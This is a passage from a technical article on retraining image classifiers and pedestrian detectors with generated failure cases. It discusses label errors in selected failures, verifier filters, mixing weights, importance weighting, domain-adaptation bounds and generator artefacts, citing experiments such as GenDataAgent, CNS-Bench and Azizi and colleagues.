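3. Generate images from the new captions and discard probable outliers.
4. Train on the remaining images together with the real ones, then start again with the updated classifier.

The filter in step 3 measures how sensitive the correct class's score is to each pixel, and how much this sensitivity varies between the three saved copies. In each class, it removes the images whose sensitivity varies least. This relies on the rule of thumb that images resembling the real data influence the classifier strongly at first and less as it learns, while outliers don't show this pattern. A mislabelled image could still pass the filter.

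### Directed against undirected generation

GenDataAgent provides the broadest comparison with undirected generation. Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on real images from six datasets, two of birds and one each of pets, flowers, food and 100 ImageNet classes. They started with a fixed set of images generated without direction, equal in number to the real ones, and added the parts of their method one at a time.

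| Training images | Flowers | Birdsnap | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 87.4% | 73.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus undirected images | 89.0% | 73.0% | 85.9% |
| Plus images based on hard examples | 90.0% | 73.6% | 86.4% |
| The same, with altered captions | 90.1% | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| The same, with the filter | 91.0% | 74.5% | 87.0% |

Undirected images added 0.7 points on average, and the complete method added 1.8. Basing images on hard examples accounted for about 0.5 points, though some of that may have come from the directed images also being new in each round. A closer comparison kept the adapted generator and the altered captions but selected images by their similarity to real ones. It averaged 86.4%, so selection by difficulty and the filter together added about 0.6 points.

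There is more reason to direct image generation when it takes a lot of compute. One directed image for every ten real images gave about the same accuracy as one undirected image for every real image, or better. Increasing the undirected images to ten for every real one lowered accuracy, especially on datasets with very similar classes.

The choice of signal mattered about as much as the direction. Li and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 87.0% when they selected hard examples by the probability of the correct class, and 86.5% when they selected them by entropy. Entropy did not do better on any of the six datasets. This result would be expected if confident errors matter. An earlier method, feedback-guided synthesis (Hemmat and colleagues, 2023), also used entropy as its signal. According to Li and colleagues, that method used feedback from the classifier only once, before training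 on the generated images.

Li and colleagues also divided the accuracy on the worst class by the accuracy on the best, to see whether the weakest classes improved. For pets, this ratio rose from 0.40 with real images to 0.48 with undirected images and 0.56 with the complete method. On Birdsnap, it was 0.00 in every case, so the classifier still recognised almost no images of at least one species.

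Go's experiment on traffic cameras shows that searching for difficult inputs may help little. Go used a language model to write five versions of each caption, then generated an image from each version. A stronger detector labelled the images, and Go measured difficulty by the target detector's loss against those labels. Go then trained the language model to prefer the version with the highest loss over the one with the lowest.

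The target detector had a higher average loss on the resulting images than on images from unchanged captions or from prompts that researchers wrote after studying its errors. But after two rounds of training on targeted images, its mean average precision was only slightly higher, at 0.384 compared with 0.380 for both alternatives. The lead was just as small, 0.366 against 0.362, when counting only objects that an earlier version of the detector had missed. For a large detector after one round, the lead over unchanged captions was 0.001, well within the variation between runs.

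One reason may be that this loss measures disagreement between two detectors. If the stronger detector misses a distant motorcycle and the target detector detects it, the loss rises and the caption looks valuable, although the target detector was right. Another may be that some images are hard in ways that traffic camera images never are.

In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used 50 techniques for altering or generating images to test systems that search for similar pictures, and had a vision-language model judge how natural the results looked. Simulated weather was among the techniques that caused the most failures while keeping the images fairly realistic. GAN-based methods were among the least realistic. They tested each technique at only one strength, so the ranking applies only to that strength,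 and they did not retrain the systems on the failures.

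## Checking the labels of generated failures

A search for failures keeps an image when the target model's answer differs from the label used to prompt the generator. This can happen because the model is wrong about a correctly labelled image, which is a genuine failure, or because the generator drew something else and the model is right. The search keeps both kinds of image because it only checks whether the answer and the label differ.

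### How selection concentrates wrong labels

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images of pedestrians half-hidden behind vans, but in 2% of them the van covers the whole person. The detector never reports a person in those 200 images, so each one counts as a miss and the search keeps them all. Of the 9,800 valid images, it keeps only those that the detector misses.

| Miss rate on valid images | Valid failures kept | Images with no visible person | Mislabelled share |
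|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,920 | 200 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
| 5% | 490 | 200 | 29% |
| 2% | 196 | 200 | 51% |

The generator is equally good in every row. The better the detector, the dirtier its generated failures, because the valid ones become scarce while the mislabelled ones don't. In general, if a share $e$ of the generator's labels is wrong, the model disagrees with a wrong label with probability $d$, and it fails on a share $m$ of valid images, the mislabelled share of the selected images is

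$$\frac{e\,d}{e\,d + (1-e)\,m}.$$

Each successful round of retraining lowers $m$, so the next round's failures need more checking. But retraining on wrong labels lowers $d$. Once a detector has learned to report people behind vans where none are visible, its output matches the wrong labels, so the next search won't find those images. The number of generated failures can therefore fall because the detector has learned the generator's mistakes.

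The effect can even be useful for testing. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes a search for inputs at the border between a model's correct and incorrect behaviour. If people can't recognise those inputs either, this counts as evidence that the model is good enough, but the same inputs would make poor training data.

### What people see in generated failures

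Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had 220 people label images that had made a classifier fail. Five programs produced these images by altering real ones. In the two datasets of digits, every original image was a five. Two people judged each altered image, and the results include only those on which they agreed. A digit image was valid if they recognised any digit in it, and it kept its label if that digit was a five.

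| Program | What it alters | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid images still a five | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid images still a five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Patches and brightness | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Individual pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generator's early layers | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
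| DeepJanus | Curves that trace the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Most of the house numbers Sinvad generated looked real, but fewer than one in ten was still a five. Retraining the classifier on them with the original label would have taught it to call other digits fives. Checking only whether the images looked valid would have caught almost none of these wrong labels, which is why *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts valid failures and label-preserving failures separately.

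The percentages come from at most 100 images per program and dataset, and the generators are old. On ImageNet, at least 83% of valid images kept their label, but each program contributed only 20 images, all with pizza as the original label. Still, the digit results show that a search can go badly wrong when it rewards any disagreement with the original label.

People also find generated failures harder to label. For Defuse, the latent search described earlier, Slack and colleagues collected labels from five people per image and measured the share who chose the most common label. On MNIST, the average was 78.9% in the failure regions and 87.2% for other generated examples. On SVHN, the averages were 66.6% and 83.2%, so typically only three or four of the five people agreed on the label of an image in a failure region. The standard errors are too large for either gap to be conclusive by itself,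 but both fit the idea that images that confuse a classifier are often ambiguous to people too.

### Labels for whole clusters and edited images

Labelling a cluster instead of every image saves work, but a small sample can miss a minority of images that don't fit the label. In Defuse, the label for 256 training images is based on a sample of ten from the cluster. If a tenth of the cluster shows a different digit, there is a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance that none of those images appear in the sample, and about 26 of the 256 training images then get a wrong label. A sample would need 29 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one that shows a different digit.

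An edited image can inherit the original's label without being labelled again, but this is safe only if the edit doesn't change what the label depends on. The face edits by Xu and colleagues preserve outlines, which doesn't protect a label such as "wearing lipstick" that depends largely on colour. Xu and colleagues kept an image only if their vision-language model confirmed both the requested attributes and the original label.

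In object detection, the label also includes the object's position. Stein and colleagues kept the type of each military vehicle from the original photograph but used a pretrained detector, GroundingDINO, to draw new boxes. The detector they were training belonged to the same family, so GroundingDINO might have missed vehicles in the same images that the target detector found hard. It is therefore important that they corrected missing and false boxes by eye.

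Checking every selected image by hand takes fairly little work, even when the model rarely fails. At a 2% miss rate, the search selects 396 of 10,000 pedestrian images, and 196 of those are valid failures. That is about two checks per usable image, compared with slightly more than one at a 40% miss rate. As the miss rate falls, the number of images that must be generated for each usable one rises much faster than the number of checks.

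### Filtering with a second model

When there are too many images for people to check, a second model can check them. *VisionFoundry* (2026), a method that trains vision-language models on synthetic images, reports the best measured result. In a manual audit of its output, 22% of the generated samples were wrong. The verifier, also a vision-language model, accepted 3.2% of the wrong samples and rejected 9.2% of the correct ones, so filtering cut the share of wrong samples from 22% to about 1%. The published percentages are consistent with an audit of 140 samples. If that was the size, the 3.2% represents one of 31 wrong samples, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

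Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated images of ImageNet classes under gradually stronger changes, such as deepening snow. They used human labels to test two filters meant to remove images that no longer showed the right class. A common filter uses CLIP to score how well an image matches the phrase "a picture of a" followed by the class name. It removed 90% of the wrong images but also 36% of the good ones, many of which were hard for classifiers. As a result, a ResNet-50 appeared more robust to the changes on the filtered images than on the images that people had approved.

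Dünkel and colleagues' own filter combines four checks. Two compare the image with text, and two compare it with the same image before the change. The filter discards any image that fails at least two checks, which removed 88% of the wrong images and only 12% of the good ones. They avoided using models trained on ImageNet in the filter because the classifiers under test had learned from ImageNet, and a filter with the same training might share their biases.

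The next table applies these rates to the pedestrian detector with a 2% miss rate, assuming that each filter is as accurate on selected failures as on generated images in general.

| Filter | No visible person (of 200) | Valid failures (of 196) | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 196 | 51% |
| CLIP and text only | 20 | 125 | 14% |
| Four checks | 24 | 172 | 12% |
| Vision-language verifier | 6 | 178 | 3% |

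That assumption is optimistic. If the verifier tends to miss the same pedestrians as the detector, it will reject many of the valid failures. If it rejects half of them instead of 9%, the mislabelled share rises only to about 6%, so the data still look clean. But half of the useful images are lost, including those in which neither model detects the pedestrian. A verifier that shares the generator's mistakes has the opposite effect and accepts mislabelled images. For example, if both models mistake a shadow under a van for a pair of legs, the verifier will accept an image with no pedestrian in it.

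A verifier's average accuracy across everything it checks can hide such weaknesses. Xu and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for most attributes, but only around 80% for emotions judged by Qwen2.5-VL, one of their two verifiers. Sad expressions were among the failures they were trying to repair. They also warn that the process can inherit and amplify biases of the generator or the verifier, for instance if either works less well for some groups of people.

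Filters that measure only how typical an image looks work poorly for rare failures. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use a VAE trained on the target model's own training data and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. The filters' verdicts matched human judgments of validity in 78% of cases. Yet both filters accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, few of which kept their label. Each also rejected at least 60 of 75 recognisable digits from DeepXplore, apparently because the backgrounds weren't completely black. Such a filter could reject an image of a pedestrian behind an obstacle just because the obstacle is unusual.

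### Discarding ambiguous images

When people disagree about an image's label, researchers usually drop the image. Riccio and Tonella did so, and Slack and colleagues discarded the labels of workers who answered "none of the above". This keeps arbitrary labels out of the training set but also removes hard cases. On SVHN, the two judges agreed on only 68–76% of images, depending on the program, so the rule removed a quarter to a third of them.

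For the pedestrian detector, the discarded images would include people at dusk with only a shoulder showing, a situation that will occur in deployment. If three out of five people see a pedestrian in an image, training can use 0.6 as the target probability instead of 1. The detector then learns to make less confident predictions on images that people find ambiguous. This doesn't help when people disagree because the image is badly generated and no camera would produce it, so someone still has to separate those images from realistic ones that are hard to label.

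### What filtering does for the retrained model

Filtering has produced small measured gains in recent repair experiments. Xu and colleagues trained their lipstick classifier on edited images with and without the vision-language check. With 1,000 added images, accuracy was 91.35% without the check and 91.69% with it. The gain was 0.06 points with 5,000 added images and 0.17 points with 10,000, both within the uncertainty of a 20,000-image validation set.

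Stein and colleagues found that removing faulty camouflage edits made no clear difference. With those edits removed, the camouflage score fell from 69.9 to 67.1 when Qwen's edits made up a quarter of the training data, but rose from 61.5 to 65.4 when they made up half.

Neither experiment tests filtering where it should matter most, on images selected because the target model got them wrong. Both added edited images without this selection, so the share of bad labels stayed near the generator's own error rate. A network can usually tolerate a few wrong labels among many right ones, but it may not tolerate a set of selected failures in which half the labels are wrong. Comparing training on such a set with and without filtering would be more informative than either result.

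Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how much error a verifier can allow. Let $p$ be the share of wrong labels before filtering, $\phi$ the share of correct examples that the verifier keeps, and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if $p\psi < (1-p)\phi$, which means that $p$ must be below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

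In their idealised setting, with two classes, unlimited generated data and no real data, a classifier trained on the filtered examples is perfect below this point and always wrong above it.

Selecting failures has the opposite effect to a verifier. In the pedestrian example, it keeps every wrong label ($\psi = 1$) but only the valid images that the detector misses ($\phi = m$). At a 40% miss rate, the threshold $p_\star$ is 29%, far above the generator's 2% error rate. At a 2% miss rate, $p_\star$ falls to 1.96%, just below the error rate, and adding a verifier with the error rates from *VisionFoundry* raises it to 36%. A real detector also trains on real images and wouldn't collapse at the threshold, but $\psi/\phi$ is worth measuring on a few hundred hand-labelled failures before any retraining.

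Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a network that computes the eigenvalues of matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the network could not pick out the better answers it produced.

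New networks trained on 10 million unchecked answers from the original model did worse than that model. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. Even a poor verifier was useful, since the new networks overtook the original at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones.

A stronger model is not always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, using the newer Llama-3 to select examples worked about as well as selecting them at random, although Llama-3 scored higher at writing summaries. Using Llama-2 itself worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn. This may help with summaries, but it would be counterproductive when searching for hard cases.

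The verifier's influence also grows with each round of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds, in theory and experiments, that filtering improves the model at first, but repeated retraining on filtered data makes the model converge to the knowledge encoded in the verifier. If the verifier is biased, the model moves away from the truth. For the pedestrian detector, a verifier that rejects images of people in wheelchairs would remove them from the added data in every round. A person who checked a sample of the rejected images each round would see the pattern.

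## Choosing how much generated data to mix in

After checking the labels, engineers have to decide how much weight to give the generated failures relative to the real data. The right weight depends on how common and how serious the failures are in deployment, and on how much the generated images differ from real ones.

### The objective as a mixture

Slack and colleagues and Chegini and Feizi both minimise the loss on real data plus $\lambda$ times the loss on generated failures. If both losses are averages, the objective can be rewritten as

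$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = (1+\lambda)\big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}\big], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The factor $1+\lambda$ doesn't affect which model has the lowest loss. The bracket is the average loss on a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of examples comes from the generated distribution and the rest from the training distribution. Choosing $\lambda$ therefore amounts to choosing a new training distribution. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a third of the examples are generated.

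If the losses are sums over $n$ real and $m$ generated examples, the generated share is $\lambda m/(n+\lambda m)$ instead. For 100,000 real and 10,000 generated images, $\lambda = 1$ gives a share of 50% with averages and 9% with sums, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from another project may give a quite different share. Some methods avoid this ambiguity by fixing the generated share of each training batch, which was 5% for Wiles and colleagues and about 3% for VIAT.

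Chegini and Feizi varied $\lambda$ and measured accuracy on real images. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy rose on held-out failures and fell on the ordinary test set. They chose 0.5, where both had levelled off. For ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 0% to 27.2% on the held-out failures and from 76.3% to 76.7% on the test set. The starting accuracy on the failures was 0% because that set contains only images the model got wrong, so almost any retraining would raise it. Training on images generated from class names alone raised it to 10.7%, so the unusual backgrounds account for about 16 of the 27 points.

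Slack and colleagues also tried a range of $\lambda$ values. For traffic signs, they kept the model with the highest accuracy on real validation images. It scored 98.1%, down from 98.8% before fine-tuning, so accuracy must have fallen at every $\lambda$ they tried. They don't report fine-tuning on real data alone, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the drop.

### Restoring the deployment shares

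Adding 10,000 generated half-hidden pedestrians to the invented detector's training set raises their share from 0.2% to 10,200/110,000, or 9.3%, compared with 1% in deployment. The importance weights that restore the deployment shares are

$$w_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{1\%}{9.27\%} \approx 0.11, \qquad w_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{99\%}{90.73\%} \approx 1.09.$$

Without weights, about 810 generated images would have reached 1%. Using 10,000 images at a low weight gives the detector more varied examples without making half-hidden pedestrians seem more common than they are.

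However, these weights correct only how often half-hidden pedestrians appear, and they are the same for generated and real images. The 200 real images then count as only about 22, which is a poor use of the most reliable examples. If the real images keep their ordinary weight of 1.09, each generated image needs a weight of about 0.09 to keep their combined share at 1%.

### When a repair is worth its side effects

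In the earlier example, a rise of 0.2 points in ordinary misses cancels the gain from cutting half-hidden misses from 40% to 20%. More generally, if a slice has deployment share $\pi$ and its miss rate falls by $g$, the miss rate on everything else can rise by

$$\frac{c\,\pi\,g}{1-\pi}$$

before the harm outweighs the benefit. Here $c$ is the cost of a miss in the slice relative to a miss elsewhere. With $c = 1$, this gives the 0.2 points above.

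Missing a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is probably worse than missing one on an open pavement. Someone on an open pavement is usually in view for many frames, so the detector can miss them in one frame and find them in the next. Someone stepping out from behind a van may be visible for less than a second before the car arrives. If missing that person is five times as bad, the repair is worthwhile as long as ordinary misses rise by less than 1 point. The formula includes only misses, so engineers also have to account for any new false alarms next to empty vans.

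If missing a half-hidden pedestrian is $c$ times as serious as missing an ordinary one, training can reflect this by multiplying the importance weight for half-hidden pedestrians by $c$. At $c \approx 10$, that weight rises from 0.11 to 1.09, the same as for ordinary pedestrians. Adding 10,000 generated images without weights therefore amounts to treating a half-hidden miss as about ten times as serious as an ordinary one. That may be reasonable, but engineers should choose it deliberately.

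### Why weights can lose their effect

Importance weights determine which errors a model avoids when it is too simple to fit every example. A large network may fit all its training examples, which leaves no tradeoff between errors for the weights to determine.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, build on a proof for linear models by Soudry and colleagues. Suppose a two-class model already classifies example $i$ correctly, with a margin $\mu_i$ that measures its distance from the decision boundary. If $s$ is the overall scale of the model's scores, the example's weighted loss is approximately

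$$w_i\,e^{-s\mu_i} = e^{-s\left(\mu_i - \ln(w_i)/s\right)}.$$

A weight of 10 thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln(10)/s$, or about $2.3/s$. Once the model classifies every example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing $s$. The shift is 2.3 at $s = 1$ but 0.023 at $s = 100$. Eventually the weights have almost no effect on the boundary, which depends on where the examples lie.

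Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 17 class weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starts. The 82% is somewhat inflated because each of those models was a majority vote of nine runs, but changing the weighting apparently made no more difference than changing the random start. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the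 effect faded.

The weights can still matter in practice, because most training stops sooner. Engineers normally fine-tune one language model for three or four passes over the data, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. L2 regularisation (a penalty on large network weights) and batch normalisation (which rescales the signals between layers) each restored some of the effect, but dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) did not.

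Weighting is therefore a reasonable choice for a short fine-tuning run on generated failures. For long training without such a penalty, it's safer to change which images the training set contains. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class shifted the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate didn't shift them back. Showing the same images less often probably won't have the same effect as removing them, since Soudry's result for linear models also covers repeated sampling. A low weight may also do little to protect against wrong labels, because a network that fits every example will eventually fit the mislabelled ones too.

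### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, work out how training on one distribution limits the error on another. With the generated distribution as the source and deployment as the target, their bound for a two-class model $f$ is

$$\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(f) \le \epsilon_{\text{gen}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \kappa.$$

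The error in deployment is at most the error on generated data, plus a term based on the divergence $d$ between generated and deployment inputs, plus $\kappa$, the lowest sum of the two error rates that any one model can achieve. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on generated inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models.

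The proof compares $f$ with that best model, $f^*$. In deployment, $f$ can be wrong only where $f^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. On generated data, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates there, and in deployment it is at most $d/2$ higher. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Engineers can estimate $d$ without labels by training a classifier to tell generated images from real ones. If its error rate is $e$, then $d/2$ is roughly $1 - 2e$. Yamaguchi and Fukuda's classifier was right 56% of the time, which gives 0.12. This is consistent with the five-point loss of accuracy they measured when training on fully generated images. A classifier that is right 95% of the time gives 0.9, and the bound then allows almost any error rate. A faint artefact can make the classifier this accurate even if it has no effect on detecting pedestrians. The estimate is only a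 lower limit on $d/2$, since a better classifier or a different pair of models might reveal a larger difference.

The bound is more useful for comparing sources than for predicting an error rate. Ben-David and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound didn't guarantee better results than guessing. But training on more distant kinds of product produced more errors on clothing.

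Comparing unlabelled images can't reveal $\kappa$. If the generator labels fully covered people as pedestrians, no model can be right about both the generated images and real ones, so $\kappa$ rises even if the generated images look perfect. Estimating $\kappa$ requires labelled real examples, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those wouldn't need data from another source. A small $\kappa$ is therefore an assumption, which the label checks described earlier make more plausible.

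They also derive a bound for training on both sources together. With $n$ real examples from the target, $m$ generated ones, a weight $\alpha$ on the generated data and a measure $v$ of the model's complexity, the part that depends on $\alpha$ is approximately

$$2\sqrt{v\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2}{m}\right)} + 2\alpha A, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}d+\kappa.$$

The square-root term is the random error from limited data, and $2\alpha A$ is the error added by using data from the wrong distribution. Once $n$ exceeds $v/A^2$, the expression is smallest at $\alpha = 0$, however large $m$ is. With numbers close to those of the review experiment ($v = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$), that threshold is about 3,130 real examples. For repairing a slice, $n$ is the number of real examples in that slice, which is 200 for half-hidden pedestrians, not 100,000.

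### Weighted mixing of real and surrogate data

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their simplest case, the task is to estimate an average from $n$ real measurements and $m$ surrogate ones whose true average is off by $\Delta$. If each measurement has variance 1, the expected squared error is

$$\alpha^2\Delta^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{m} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n}.$$

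Suppose $n = 200$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. Using only real data gives an error of 0.0050. Pooling all the measurements equally gives the surrogate data 98% of the weight and nearly doubles the error, to 0.0097. The best weight for the surrogate data is $\alpha = 0.33$, which gives an error of 0.0033.

In the formula from Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, some surrogate data always helps if $\alpha$ is chosen correctly, whereas the bound by Ben-David and colleagues can favour using none. This is because the mismatch term in the formula is $\alpha^2\Delta^2$, which is negligible for small $\alpha$, while the term in the bound is $2\alpha A$, which grows in proportion to $\alpha$ from the start. The bound covers the worst case, so it may be too pessimistic for an ordinary model when it favours discarding the generated data.

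For real models, they propose an approximate scaling law for the excess error, meaning the error above the lowest achievable level:

$$\alpha^2 R_s(\infty) + \Big[\alpha^2\big(R_s(m)-R_s(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta} + (1-\alpha)^2 R_r(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}.$$

$R_r(n)$ is the excess error after training on $n$ real examples alone, and $R_s(m)$ is the excess error on real test data after training on $m$ surrogate examples alone. Engineers train on each source separately at a few sizes, fit the curves and the exponent $\beta$, and find the $\alpha$ that minimises the formula. They can then predict whether more surrogate data is worthwhile before generating it.

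The law matched most of the experiments well, including tests with film reviews, small photographs and cancer patients' gene activity. Adding surrogate data generally lowered the error when $\alpha$ was well chosen, but could raise it when the data was not weighted. The surrogates were simulated data or other real datasets, so the law still needs testing on images from a generator, especially images selected because a model fails on them.

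In one of their simulations, surrogate data generated by an unrelated rule still reduced the error, because it kept the model from fitting random quirks of the real sample. A small improvement after adding generated pedestrians therefore doesn't prove that the detector learned anything about pedestrians. Adding the same number of generated images of ordinary scenes instead would be a useful control.

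### Mixing curves for generated images

Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, measured how a classifier's accuracy changes as generated images come to outnumber real ones in its training data. They adapted Imagen, a text-to-image model, to the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, then added the images it generated to that set. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs for two sizes of generated image.

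| Generated images per real image | 256 × 256 pixels | 1024 × 1024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.39% | 76.39% |
| 1 | 77.61% | 78.12% |
| 2 | 77.16% | 77.48% |
| 3 | 76.52% | 76.75% |
| 4 | 76.09% | 76.34% |
| 9 | 75.04% | 73.70% |

Accuracy peaked at one generated image per real image, and the gain was gone at four to one. Unweighted pooling should produce this pattern, because generated images make up 90% of the training data at nine to one, and training on them alone gave about 69% accuracy. Giving generated images a lower weight might have preserved the gain, but the table includes no such runs. At one to one, stronger classifiers generally gained less. ResNet-50 gained 1.8 points, and the much larger ResNet-RS-152 gained 0.3.

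With images of only 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy was still rising at a ratio of nine to one. *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023) reports a similar pattern on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of low-resolution images. One network's accuracy rose from 53.98% to 63.15%, with diminishing returns but no decline. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small images contain less information, which leaves more for augmentation to add.

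Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, generated training images with text-to-image models that hadn't been adapted to ImageNet. When classifiers were trained only on these images, their loss on real photographs fell as a power of the number of images, up to about four million, but more slowly than with real training images. They attribute this mainly to concepts that the generators couldn't draw. Generated images were most useful when there were fewer than about 500,000 real ones, or when the test images differed greatly from the training photographs, as sketches do. Rare failures fit the first condition because there are few real images of them, but generated images can help only if the generator can draw those failures.

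These curves are from 2023 and describe undirected generation. In the later experiments with targeted images described earlier, a small share was often enough. *GenDataAgent* (2025) matched the results of undirected images with a tenth as many directed ones. Adding more edited images brought almost no further gain in *SafeFix* (2025) and lowered the camouflage score for Stein and colleagues (2026).

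None of these ratios transfers directly to another detector, so engineers have to compare several values of $\lambda$ on real validation images, scoring the slice and everything else separately. Small slices make this difficult. If 100 of the 200 real half-hidden pedestrians are set aside for validation, a miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. Even with 10,000 ordinary pedestrians, a miss rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.22 points, which is slightly more than the rise in that miss rate that would cancel the repair.

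## How generated data departs from deployment conditions

A mixing weight limits the influence of generated images, but it can't make them more like the images a deployed camera records. The two may differ even when every label is correct. The table lists the main kinds of difference for the pedestrian detector.

| Departure | Cause | Effect on the detector | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
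| Artefacts | The generator leaves a trace that no camera produces | Depends on the trace instead of the person | Predictions change when the generator redraws an irrelevant patch | Generate empty scenes too, and finish training on real images |
| Impossible scenes | The generator breaks physical rules | Gives reliable cues less weight | More false alarms on real images | Edit real photographs |
| Failures that never occur in use | The search goes beyond deployment conditions | Side effects without a benefit | Misses fall on generated images only | Restrict the search |
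| Failures the generator can't produce | Its training data lack them | The weakness remains | Real failures resemble no generated image | Collect real examples |
| Later changes | Streets, cameras or rules change | Training targets an old problem | Recent images differ from older ones | Generate again from recent examples |

### Artefacts as shortcuts

Suppose engineers add 10,000 generated images of half-hidden pedestrians to 200 real ones, and every generated image has the same faint texture. Since the engineers generated nothing else, every image with the texture contains a pedestrian, so a detector can get all 10,000 right by responding to the texture. Once it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the pedestrian in each image, the loss on each is only 0.01, and these images have almost no further effect on training. No image in deployment has the texture, so the detector still has to rely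 on what it learned from the 200 real examples.

Using the same pipeline to generate 10,000 scenes of vans with nobody behind them breaks the link between the pipeline's trace and the presence of a person. Only half of the images with the trace then contain a person, so a detector that uses the trace alone has an average loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per generated image. To lower that loss, the detector has to use the visible part of the person. The empty scenes need the same vans, streets and lighting as the scenes with people, or the detector could learn to rely on a difference in style instead.

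Empty scenes don't remove every shortcut, however. Suppose the real images also show 20,000 vans with nobody behind them, so that only 200 of the 20,200 real vans, or 1%, have a half-hidden pedestrian. A large network could learn to look for legs only when an image has the generator's trace, and otherwise to report that nobody is there. It would then be right about all the generated vans and 99% of the real ones.

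Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove a general version of this. If a real dataset links a class to an irrelevant property, such as the background, adding synthetic images cannot make the class independent of the combination of that property and the image's source (real or synthetic). The added images don't change the real ones, so the original link remains among them.

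Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured such a shortcut. They wanted to stop models from inferring a person's gender from surrounding objects. For each photograph, they used a diffusion model to replace the person with one of the other gender, and added the result to the training data. This balanced the genders overall, but not within the photographs or the generated images separately. If the training photographs had 2.3 men for every woman, as the test set did, the generated images had 2.3 women for every man.

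For the test, they had the generator redraw a random body part in real photographs. This added the trace without changing the proportion of men and women. They then counted how often a model predicted "man" for each time it predicted "woman". The results for one image classifier, Swin-T, were:

| Training images | Men per woman, original photographs | Men per woman, partly redrawn |
|---|---|---|
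| Real only | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Real plus generated people of the other gender | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Generated people of both genders only | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The correct ratio of men to women was 2.3 in both tests. After training on the mixture, redrawing a hand or a head was enough to make "woman" the more common prediction. The effect was smaller in other models, and the ratio for BLIP-2, which writes captions, fell only from 2.3 to 1.8. When all the people in the training data were generated, the trace left by generation no longer indicated gender and the predictions barely changed. Swin-T's mean average precision for objects fell slightly, from 72.8 to 71.9. These results support using the same pipeline for scenes with and without a pedestrian.

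Engineers can run the same test on the pedestrian detector by redrawing patches of road in real photographs. This test is more informative than training a classifier to tell generated images from real ones, because the classifier may pick up traces of generation that the detector doesn't use.

Another remedy is to train on generated and real data in separate stages. Qraitem and colleagues first trained a network on a balanced set of generated images, then fine-tuned it on real ones, so it never fit both at once. One of their datasets contained large and small dogs and two kinds of birds, with most images of each class showing one type of background. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background.

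| Training | Real test images | Generated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | – |
| Generated only | 51.2% | – |
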